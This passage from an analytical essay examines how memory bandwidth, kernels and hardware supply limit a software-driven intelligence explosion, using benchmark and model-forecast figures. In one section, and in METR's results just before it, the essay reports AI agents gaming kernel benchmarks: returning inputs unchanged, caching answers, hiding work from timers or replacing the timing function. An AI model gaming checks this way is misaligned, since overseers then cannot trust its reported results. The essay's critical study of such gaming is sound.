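Efficiency gains in recent models have therefore reduced data movement as well as arithmetic. But forecasters can't infer the fall in bytes moved per token from the training estimates, because the two depend on different inventions. Tadepalli makes a sensible compromise, giving half the weight to the price estimate and dividing the rest among three estimates based on training, which yields about 2.5-fold per year.

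A lower cost for a given capability also doesn't make the best models cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer. During a software intelligence explosion, a developer would likewise have to choose between running more copies of a model and running a more capable one.

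### How much is left to save

Lower precision has the least room left. Going from 4.5 bits per number to a single bit would save only another factor of 4.5, or about two halvings, and the loss of precision would probably damage the model long before it reached one bit.

The cache is much further from its theoretical minimum. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 130,000, which takes 17 bits, or a little over 2 bytes, to record. The 890 bytes that V4.1-Flash stores per token contain no information that isn't already in the text and the weights. They save the chips from repeating calculations, so the practical minimum depends on how much recalculation a developer will accept in order to store less. DeepSeek already accepts some for the window of recent tokens, which it no longer keeps in long-term storage. If the data are missing when a conversation resumes, the chips process the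 last 128 tokens again. The result is only approximate, but DeepSeek found almost no loss of quality.

Chips don't have to read all of a model's stored knowledge for every token. Besides its main network, V4.1-Flash has lookup tables with 196 billion weights, indexed by sequences of two to four tokens. Each token requires only about 12 kilobytes from these tables. The text alone determines which rows the model needs, so the system can fetch them in advance from ordinary, cheaper memory. Such tables can supply facts about common phrases, but they can't replace the weights that do the reasoning.

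Savings from different methods also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold saving in small models, but multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Measured in doublings, the combined saving was a third smaller than expected. These were savings in training arithmetic, but methods that save bytes also interfere with one another. For example, speculative decoding interferes with batching and with mixture-of-experts.

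Shrinking the caches stops helping once reading data takes less time than the arithmetic. This is the case in the example with 100,000 copies of V4.1-Flash at peak speeds, so halving the cache again would not produce more tokens. To get more, researchers would also have to reduce the arithmetic.

Compact models also remain weaker at some of the work an automated researcher would have to do. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash has less knowledge than V4-Pro and needs a larger thinking budget to reach comparable reasoning results, so the extra tokens it generates offset part of the saving per token. V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on many standard agent tests, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

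## AI systems that speed up their own kernels and serving software

A model's design determines the minimum data and arithmetic each token needs. How close chips come to that minimum depends on kernels, the low-level programs that control which data a chip fetches, in what order, and how long the data stays next to the arithmetic units. A large model can need dozens of kernels, and experts used to spend weeks or months writing the fastest ones by hand. AI agents can now do much of this work, including for the kernels they run on.

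### How FlashAttention avoids memory traffic

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known kernel that moves less data without changing the result. In prefill and training, a simple attention kernel calculates a table with one score for every pair of tokens. For 64,000 tokens, one attention head has about 4 billion scores, which take up 8.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The head's queries take up only 16 megabytes in total, as do its keys and its values.

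The simple kernel writes this table to HBM, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads them again to blend the values. Moving 8.2 gigabytes four times takes about 8 milliseconds on the Blackwell-class die described earlier, but the multiplications take only about 2.

FlashAttention instead divides the table into tiles small enough to stay on the chip, and discards each tile after using it. This is difficult because the weight of each value is *e*^score divided by the sum of *e*^score over the whole row, so it seems to require every score in advance. FlashAttention gets around this with running totals. For each query, the chip keeps the largest score so far (*m*), a sum (*S*) and a blended output (*O*). When a score *s* with value *v* arrives, the new totals are

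*m*′ = the larger of *m* and *s*

*S*′ = *S* × *e*^(*m* − *m*′) + *e*^(*s* − *m*′)

*O*′ = *O* × *e*^(*m* − *m*′) + *v* × *e*^(*s* − *m*′)

After the last tile, the result is *O*/*S*. Suppose the scores are 2 and 4 and the values are 10 and 20. After the first score, *m* is 2, *S* is 1 and *O* is 10. The second score raises *m* to 4, so the old totals are multiplied by *e*^−2, or about 0.135. *S* becomes 1.135, *O* becomes 21.35, and the result is 18.8, the same as when both scores are available at once.

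According to *AutoKernel* (2026), FlashAttention made attention two to four times as fast, and its second version reached 50% to 73% of the peak arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's A100. Engineers have had to redesign it for later chips because the bottleneck moved. On Blackwell, calculating exponentials and accessing on-chip memory became bottlenecks. FlashAttention helps less in decode, because the chip still has to read every cached key and value that the model uses.

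### What serving software adds

Serving software assigns requests to chips and manages their caches. Many operators run prefill and decode on separate machines because a long prefill would otherwise interrupt other users' decoding, and the two phases work best with different batch sizes. The prefill machine then has to send the cache to the decode machine. For DeepSeek-V3 with 128,000 tokens of input, the cache is 4.5 gigabytes, which takes a tenth of a second to send over a link that carries 45 gigabytes per second.

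The software can also reuse caches. If many agents start from the same instructions or code, the chips can do the prefill for that shared part once and store one copy of the results. During decode, a suitable kernel can read the shared part once for the whole batch. If 100 agents have 128,000 tokens of context each and share the first 100,000, this cuts the amount of cache data the chips read by a factor of about 4.4.

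Overlapping communication with computation saves time without reducing the number of bytes moved. The software splits a batch in two, and the chips exchange results for one half while they calculate the other. The total time falls from the sum of communication and computation time to the longer of the two, so this can at most double the speed. It doesn't help a single copy working alone, which has no batch to split.

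### The first evidence that AI can write kernels

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster than it had been with rules designed by experts. Dividing a multiplication differently doesn't change which products the chip adds up, so there was little risk of wrong results. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, and it cut the engineering time for optimizing kernels from weeks to days.

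The faster multiplication kernel reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by 19%, so this kernel must have taken up only about 5% of total training time.

Gains are probably easier to find in code that kernel experts have not tuned. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year in use, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

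METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each involve speeding up a piece of untuned code written in PyTorch, a standard library for AI programming. An agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini made 300 attempts per task, often starting from its better earlier ones, and its code ran 1.81 times as fast as the original on average. Taking the best result from several models raised the average to 2.01. Optimizing a task with o3-mini paid for itself after about 27 hours of use on an H100 GPU.

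METR accepted a kernel if its outputs were within 0.01 of the original's. It removed 45 tasks with defects, such as outputs that barely depended on the inputs, and rejected one kernel that had apparently reused a correct answer left in memory. It also warned that the baseline was weak. Leading developers probably spend about five engineer-years on each model architecture, roughly 100,000 times what METR's agents used. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

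### Speed-ups that came from flaws in the test

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured speed-ups depend on the test conditions. PyTorch can multiply matrices much faster if the user changes one setting, with a small loss of precision. Zhang and colleagues turned this setting on for the baseline and also tested each kernel on hidden inputs. The average speed-up of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. The models had five tries per task and no feedback, so agents that can test and revise their work should do better.

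The fairer baseline caused most of the drop, but some kernels had skipped some or all of the required computation. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the original test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned them unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports a kernel with an apparent 283-fold speed-up that wrote only 0.3% of its output. It passed because the correct numbers were so small that zeros were within the permitted error.

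Agents also cheat on stricter benchmarks. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from NVIDIA, flagged 14.5% of its agents' submissions for cheating. Some kernels stored the answer from the first run and returned it in later ones. Others did their work where the timer could not detect it, or replaced the timing function. The creator of an independent benchmark, described on the funding platform Manifund, audits every result and has disqualified several apparent successes.

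Proving mathematically that two kernels always give the same result would be safer than testing them on any set of inputs. But *LARK* (2026) notes that one recent tool can prove this only for simple kernels that handle each number separately, so it doesn't cover attention. Until such tools improve, a developer that lets agents rewrite its kernels also has to check that its models still train stably and perform as well as before.

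### Agents against the best human kernels

Later agents have been tested against kernels that experts had already tuned. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a target speed and access to NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, with no special tools or advice on optimization. On 8 of 10 operations, its kernels averaged 1.14 to 2.34 times the speed of the best open-source kernels. On the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, they ran at 0.77 times the speed of the original.

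In one session, Fable 5.1 worked for 8.9 hours on a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Its first version took 302 microseconds, compared with 125 for the kernel it had to beat. It switched methods twice, each time after measurements showed that the old method couldn't get much faster, and its final version took about 96 microseconds.

Chen and colleagues checked every kernel themselves after the sessions. All 12 kernels for the four main operations passed, but only 22 of the 26 for the other seven operations did, even though the model had written its own checks. When Fable 5.1 had to write one solution for all of an operation's input sizes, its kernels' average speed fell from 1.18 to 0.71 times that of the reference kernels.

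Models have improved quickly. On the same 12 tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels. But expert help can make up for a weaker model. NVIDIA's *AVO* (2026), an agent built on the still older Opus 4.6, had access to technical documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its attention kernels ran at 1.18 times the speed of FlashAttention-4.

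In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote FlashAttention kernels that were 1.10 times as fast as the best available on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's own library was still faster in ordinary prefill and in batched decode, which matters most for running many copies of a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports a much larger speed-up. On a kernel task, the model's best code ran 431 times as fast as the starting code, compared with 399 times for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so a skilled engineer could have achieved most of the gain in a week.

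The same document reports a bug in a related test, in which models speed up the training of a small language model. Runs had used different types of processor, and repeating them on a single type changed one model's score by 59%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that by September the company had stopped running these automated tests because recent models had exceeded the highest human results on many of them.

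| Source | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, kernel task | Starting code | 431 |
| METR, best of several models | Plain PyTorch | 2.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | PyTorch with its fast setting | 0.88 |
| Google DeepMind, matrix multiplication | Experts' rules | 1.23 |
| Chen and colleagues, Fable 5.1 | Best open-source kernels | 0.77 to 2.34 |
| *Ask, Don't Equip*, attention | Fastest kernels available | 1.07 to 1.10 |

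The rows come from different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, the very large speed-up came from improving slow code, and the gains over the fastest existing kernels are about 10%.

### What a faster kernel does for a whole model

The effect of a kernel on a whole model depends on how much of the running time it takes up. If an operation takes a share *s* of the total and becomes *g* times as fast, then

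share of total time saved = *s* × (1 − 1/*g*), added up over all operations

Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares on A100 GPUs. For a distilled model with 70 billion weights, matrix multiplication and attention took 86% of the time, and they treated the existing kernels for both as optimal. Only 9% went to operations that AI-written kernels could readily improve. Even if those operations took no time, the model would be only 1.10 times as fast. Based on the speed-ups they measured for GPT-5.6, they expect savings of 1.3% to 2.5% for language models.

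That forecast assumes nobody can speed up the other 86% of the time. The A100's kernels are mature because the chip dates from 2020, but agents have beaten some expert-written attention kernels on newer chips. If agents made the work in that 86% run 10% faster, they would save about 8% of the total time, several times as much as Agarwal and colleagues expect.

Developers already use their own models for this work. Harris quotes OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, as saying that GPT-6 Astra can write high-performance kernels for NVIDIA's chips. Harris also reports that optimizations by OpenAI's models contributed to the speed of Astra's Ultrafast mode.

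### Why these gains run out

Lin and colleagues compare kernels' running times with the shortest time that the hardware's roofline allows. In the median case, their agents closed about 63% of the gap between a baseline and this limit. Some kernels that ran ten times as fast as PyTorch still took more than ten times the shortest possible time. *SOLAR* (2026) applies the same method to KernelBench and finds that plain PyTorch takes 4.3 times the shortest possible time for single operations and 54.6 times for whole models, which limits the speed-up that any kernel can achieve over plain PyTorch.

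Leading training runs use 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic, according to Together AI's summary of Fu's argument. A program at that level can become at most five times as fast unless it needs fewer operations. A memory-bound kernel has a similar limit, which depends on how much of the memory bandwidth it already uses.

The step in training that updates the weights already runs almost as fast as memory bandwidth allows. For a model with 14.7 billion weights, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the chip has to move 88 gigabytes, which should take 59 milliseconds at the bandwidth an A100 achieves in practice. They measured 56 milliseconds. Rewriting the code can't make this step much faster unless the new code moves fewer bytes.

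Decode for a small model is also getting close to the memory bandwidth limit. According to Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, AI agents rewrote and combined the kernels of Llama 3.2 1B and reached 2,118 tokens per second on a B200, 28% more than hand-written kernels. The model has about 1.2 billion weights. If each takes two bytes, a B200 can read them all about 3,200 times per second, so the agents' version already runs at about two-thirds of the bandwidth limit.

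| Program | Share of the limit reached | Largest remaining gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training runs, Fu's figure | 20% of arithmetic | 5 times | 2.3 |
| Decode in real systems, Epoch AI's estimate | 30% of bandwidth | 3.3 times | 1.7 |
| FlashAttention-2 on an A100 | 50% to 73% of arithmetic | 1.4 to 2 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, agents' version | about 66% of bandwidth | 1.5 times | 0.6 |
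| Weight update on an A100 | nearly all achievable bandwidth | almost none | 0 |

Repeated work on the same kernel produces smaller and smaller speedups. Suppose a kernel takes five times the shortest possible time, and each round of work removes half of the excess. Its running time falls from 5 times the minimum to 3, then to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so successive rounds make it 1.67, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.2 times as fast. The total speedup can never exceed fivefold, however many AI researchers work on it. A software intelligence explosion requires software efficiency to keep doubling. Kernel work could provide about two doublings in this example, and later ones would have to come from models that need fewer operations or move fewer bytes.

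### How a bounded gain can shorten the early stage

Better kernels can speed up both the AI researchers and their experiments. In the earlier formula for the speed of research, doubling labour and experimental compute together doubles the speed, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Extra labour alone would be limited by the shortage of experiments. In Ord's model of the feedback loop, a speedup from better kernels raises the constant *k* and leaves the exponent *p* unchanged.

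Suppose again that software efficiency doubles in 12 months, and that each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If better kernels double the output of every chip at the start, the first doubling takes 6 months, and the tenth takes a little over 2 months instead of almost 5. Every doubling takes half as long, and most of the time saved comes early because the early doublings are the longest. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the same gain would still halve the time for every doubling, but progress would still slow down.

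The gain could also come quickly, since Fable 5.1 needed hours for each kernel, while new chips take many months. It is unclear whether leading developers can still gain a full doubling, because they already invest heavily in their kernels and publish little about them. In September, Anthropic still had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

Each new model design needs new kernels, which creates new room for optimization. A design that halves the bytes in theory may save almost nothing until someone writes those kernels. In the earlier test, for example, two of three methods for 4-bit weights gave little speed-up. Fable 5.1's largest gain was on Gated DeltaNet, which is much newer than ordinary attention. The saving comes from the design, but agents that write kernels in hours can shorten the delay before researchers benefit from it.

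Agents can also make unfamiliar chips usable sooner. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels needed to run prefill for one model on AMD GPUs. Anthropic says this took about three days, while such work used to take up to 12 months.

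## How soon new memory and interconnects could help

A software intelligence explosion by definition adds no chips, but companies would keep installing new ones during it. In Davidson's fast case, effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, in under a year. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total grows 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, a year of deliveries would add about two doublings of bandwidth, mostly on chips designed and ordered before the explosion began.

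Hardware matters much more if the acceleration is slow. In the earlier example, software efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time, and each further doubling takes 10% less time. Efficiency therefore doubles only twice in the first 23 months, while bandwidth growing at the present rate would double almost four times.

### Faster stacks and more stacks

The most immediate improvement is HBM4, which reached the market in 2026. According to Ma and Patterson, it has twice as many connections per stack as HBM3E and about 1.6 times the maximum bandwidth.

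Total bandwidth also depends on how many stacks the industry can make. When memory is scarce, putting twice as many stacks on each chip doubles each chip's bandwidth but halves the number of chips that can be made, so total bandwidth stays the same. Even if every new stack were 1.6 times as fast as the old ones, the number of stacks would have to grow 2.5-fold in a year for total bandwidth to grow 4.1-fold.

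Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck in AI chip production moved from packaging to HBM in 2025. The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are effectively sold out, and the shortage is expected to last through 2027. AI chips already used more than 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, so their designers can't get much more by outbidding other customers. To increase supply, memory makers have to convert ordinary DRAM lines or build new factories.

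Converting a production line to HBM sacrifices a lot of ordinary memory. In a talk reported in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron said that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, a standard type of DRAM, for the same capacity. The gap grows with every generation. HBM sells for about five times as much per bit, so a wafer of HBM brings in roughly 1.7 times as much revenue, before subtracting the extra cost of stacking and packaging.

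That advantage can disappear when ordinary memory becomes expensive. By the third quarter of 2026, contract prices for ordinary DRAM were about 3.5 times their level at the end of 2025. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion to HBM4 and shifting capacity towards ordinary DRAM. HBM buyers may have to pay more to keep their share. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources think HBM prices could more than double that year.

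HBM was becoming more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. Their source is a bank's report from 2024, so the last part of that rise was probably a forecast. For DDR4, an older standard memory, the price per gigabyte fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, and the price per unit of bandwidth fell 55%. Taller HBM stacks and denser memory dies are harder to make. DRAM density is also growing more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the latest, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten.

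### Flash memory for the weights

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash, the type of memory in solid-state drives, in the way that HBM stacks DRAM. The table compares single stacks using Ma and Patterson's approximate figures. The time for a full read is calculated from the first two rows.

| | HBM4 | High-bandwidth flash |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
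| Time to read the full stack | 29 ms | 313 ms |
| Delay before data arrive | 10–100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Power | 40 W | under 80 W |

Flash wears out when a system writes to it too often, so the constantly changing KV caches have to stay in HBM. Moving the fixed weights to flash would leave more HBM for caches.

Moving the weights to flash would help small groups of chips most. Eight of the Blackwell-class dies described earlier can hold DeepSeek-V3's weights and 33 copies with 128,000 tokens of context each. With the weights in flash, the same dies would have room for about 180 copies. If each die had one flash stack, reading all the weights would take about 51 milliseconds, so each copy would run at a little under half its former speed, and total output would rise about 2.5-fold. A group of 128 dies would gain very little,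 because the weights take up only about 5% of its memory.

Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, modelled a similar system and found that flash raised decode throughput 2.2-fold over GPUs with HBM alone. They also address the way reading flash gradually disturbs the data stored nearby, which forces the controller to rewrite each block after roughly 100,000 to 1 million reads. A block has about 1,000 pages, so a model that reads all its weights in every pass would reach that threshold after 100 to 1,000 passes, or 5 to 50 seconds at 20 passes per second.

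Each rewrite takes about 55 milliseconds, long enough to delay the model. *FLINT* avoids this by giving every flash die a spare section for rewriting while the other sections continue to serve reads. Flash can withstand only a limited number of rewrites, and this approach would still use up some of them, although mixture-of-experts models would need fewer because they read only some of their weights.

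High Bandwidth Flash (HBF) is unlikely to help before 2028. In August 2025, Sandisk, which first proposed the technology, planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026. A year later, Sandisk and SK Hynix published the first technical specification (Sandisk, 2026), which allows bandwidths from about 0.4 to 3.0 terabytes per second (TechRadar, *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*). By then Sandisk had finished designing its first product, but TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) reports that samples are now due in 2027 and mass production in 2028.

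### Arithmetic closer to memory

Another approach is to put small processors on the memory dies, which shortens the distance between memory and arithmetic and gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But the software then has to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Llama 3 405B would need roughly 6,000 to 13,000 such pieces. The processors are also slower and less efficient because they are made with processes designed for DRAM.

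Ma and Patterson prefer to keep the processor on a separate die close to the memory. This gives 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes, so the same model would need only about 13 to 25 of them. Putting the arithmetic units in the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of every HBM stack, keeps the bandwidth of ordinary HBM but reduces power by a factor of two to three.

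Custom 3D designs stack memory directly on a processor and connect the two across their whole surface instead of along the edge. They can deliver more bandwidth than HBM, but the stack has less surface for removing heat. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor more slowly, since decode needs little arithmetic. That would make the chip less useful for training and prefill. 3D stacking can also reduce memory capacity. The 3D-stacked chip that Davies and colleagues modelled has less than a fifth of the memory of their HBM4 chip.

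The version that uses the base die is closer to deployment than stacking DRAM on a processor. OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD are working on custom base dies for HBM4, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. For stacking, Ma and Patterson cite only research proposals and a concept from AMD.

### Links with less delay

Once a system has HBM4, shortening the delays between chips speeds up a single fast copy more than adding memory bandwidth does. On 128 of Davies and colleagues' HBM4 chips, Llama 3 405B spends about 0.18 milliseconds per token reading weights and 0.57 milliseconds synchronizing. Doubling the bandwidth again would raise its speed from 1,350 to about 1,530 tokens per second, while halving the latency would raise it to almost 2,200. Lower latency would help much less when the chips' memory is full of caches, because reading memory then takes up most of the time.

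Ma and Patterson propose arranging the links so that messages pass through fewer switches, even if this reduces bandwidth. Switches can also add up partial results in transit, as some of NVIDIA's already do. They also suggest, more radically, continuing with an earlier result when a message arrives late, if the model's answers remain good enough.

Optical links help mainly by connecting chips that are farther apart. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through glass fibre, so a 20-metre connection adds only 0.1 microseconds to a synchronization that takes 1.5 microseconds in Davies and colleagues' model. Most of the delay must come from something else, so replacing copper with fibre of the same length would hardly reduce it. But copper carries very fast signals only a few metres, while optical links could join several racks into one fast group, so that more chips could share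 the work of a layer or a single set of weights.

Data centres already connect racks with fibre, using separate modules to convert electrical signals into light. The next step is to put these converters in the same package as the chip. This would save power by shortening the electrical path, but it would make the package harder to build and repair.

### Chips that keep the model on the silicon

The fast commercial services described earlier already use chips that store the model in SRAM. A Groq chip moves data at 150 terabytes per second, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. But these chips have little capacity. A whole Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, while the largest HBM4 stack holds 64. Even with no weights on it, a wafer has room for only about ten of DeepSeek-V3's 128,000-token caches, so these chips are better suited to running a few fast copies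 of a model than a large workforce of them.

SRAM-based chips have an advantage during a memory shortage because they need advanced logic wafers instead of HBM. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. AI companies can therefore get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, though Epoch AI expects the wafers to become scarcer too. The estimate of 70 million terabytes per second leaves out Groq and Cerebras, so it understates total bandwidth.

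*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* goes further and proposes building a model's weights into the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them, although it still needs memory for its caches. But the chip can run only one model, so a developer would have to manufacture new chips for each successor. If a new model took three months to train and the chips took at least as long to make, the hardware would usually be a generation behind. It would be further behind in a fast software explosion.

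### How long each step takes

A developer can get more of an existing chip fairly quickly if suppliers have capacity. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that the logic dies are produced 12 weeks before a finished chip is sold, and the memory and packaging 8 weeks before.

New kinds of memory take much longer. Sandisk's HBF needs well over a year to get from a finished design to mass production, and that delay alone is longer than the fast software explosion. During that time, Sandisk has to make samples, customers have to check that the memory works reliably with their own chips, and factories have to learn to produce it in volume.

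A new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of a memory factory at $15–20 billion. Some memory factories are already under construction, but SK Hynix's new plants aren't expected to ease the shortage before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Those plants could help during an explosion that began in 2028. Factories ordered in response to the explosion would open too late to help in its first two years.

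These delays don't prevent AI from improving chips in the longer run. Davidson and colleagues argue that if better software alone could not sustain an explosion, better software and chip designs together might. They call this an AI-technology explosion. It would not require AI to improve the factories, so it could start with existing production lines.

### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI can probably shorten the design stage. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, argues that AI could cut the exploration of new chip architectures from ten months or more to less than ten weeks. In each attempt, Sankaralingam's system received only the problem from a published paper and had to invent a mechanism to solve it. It produced a workable mechanism in about 95% of attempts and sometimes arrived at the published solution. However, another language model judged the results,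 and the paper gives the number of attempts as 165 in one place and 475 in another.

Agents have also done more detailed design work. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a system that took 80 hours to design a chip for running TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), agents did especially well with tools that turn ordinary program code into circuits. The paper suggests that OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip, announced in August, in a similar way, but notes that the company has released no details of the process. In *RFChipAgent*, Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that agents greatly reduced the effort needed to design an amplifier for radio signals, a type of circuit that usually takes a lot of manual work. People still supervised the agents.

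*Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) predicts that fully automatic design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved. This is an opinion, and *CHIA* (2026) describes the results so far as early and isolated. Even if the prediction is right, design is only part of the wait. If a new chip takes three years, one of them for design, a hundredfold speed-up in design would still leave a little over two years.

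Checking a design is also more important for chips than for software. *Design Conductor 2.0* estimates that the masks for one chip design on the newest manufacturing process cost more than $30 million. A leading AI company that spends billions of dollars per quarter on computing could afford several failed attempts. The lost time would be harder to make up, because each serious error in a finished chip means waiting months for a corrected one.

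AI-assisted design would help soonest with chips that existing factories can make from parts already in production. A new SRAM-based chip might take several months from first idea to first delivery if the agents made no serious mistakes. Faster design would help much less with HBM, which is scarce because factory capacity is limited, or with HBF, whose first die is already designed.

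## Data-movement limits inside models of an intelligence explosion

In formal models of a software intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether better software adds research labour faster than further improvements become harder to find.

### Why returns above one mean acceleration

In Forethought's report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the race with a toy model. Identical AI researchers each write one paper a month, and the findings reduce the compute each one needs. At first the chips can run only one researcher, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two.

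Suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases. Progress stays at a constant pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

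The returns to research effort, *r*, measure how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do the work, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above one, the multiplier is below one and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.71 in the accelerating case. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly as fast as leading AI systems improve today with the help of new chips.

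Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. An algorithm that halves the arithmetic but leaves memory-bound copies no faster would not count. But their evidence is mostly about training arithmetic. The best data come from an Epoch AI study of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort (range 0.8 to 2.4). Eth and Davidson raise this to between 1 and 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements made after training, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips would stop growing. They put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, provided people don't intervene to slow it.

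### How much progress could fit into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens once AI can do all AI research. They assume that a company can then replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as a person. In their central case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, and *r* then determines whether it speeds up further.

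Their central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from the same figure of 1.4 and raise it to 4 to account for better capabilities and post-training methods. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Most of these steps are judgements, and removing any one of the larger ones would change the estimate a lot.

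Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from chips and software in a recent year. They attribute half of those gains to each, so software alone has to make six years of progress at its recent pace to deliver three years of total progress, or about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

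In the simulation, physical limits weaken the loop long before they stop it. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researchers. Each time software doubles, *r* falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. With the central values, *r* drops below one after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or slightly less than two orders of magnitude. Software keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly. They warn that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might fall much sooner or stay high almost until the ceiling.

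Davidson and Houlden largely guess where the ceiling is. They first compare the arithmetic needed to train an AI researcher, which they assume is 10^28 FLOP, with the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then estimate how far software could improve on the brain. They credit AI with a 3- to 100-fold gain from escaping constraints such as the brain's slow signals and the need to send them through three-dimensional tissue. They note that AI chips have constraints of their own, "e.g. around memory access", which reduce this gain, but they don't estimate by how much. The gain is one of several guesses behind the ceiling, and the memory wall enters their model nowhere else.

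### Tadepalli's two conditions

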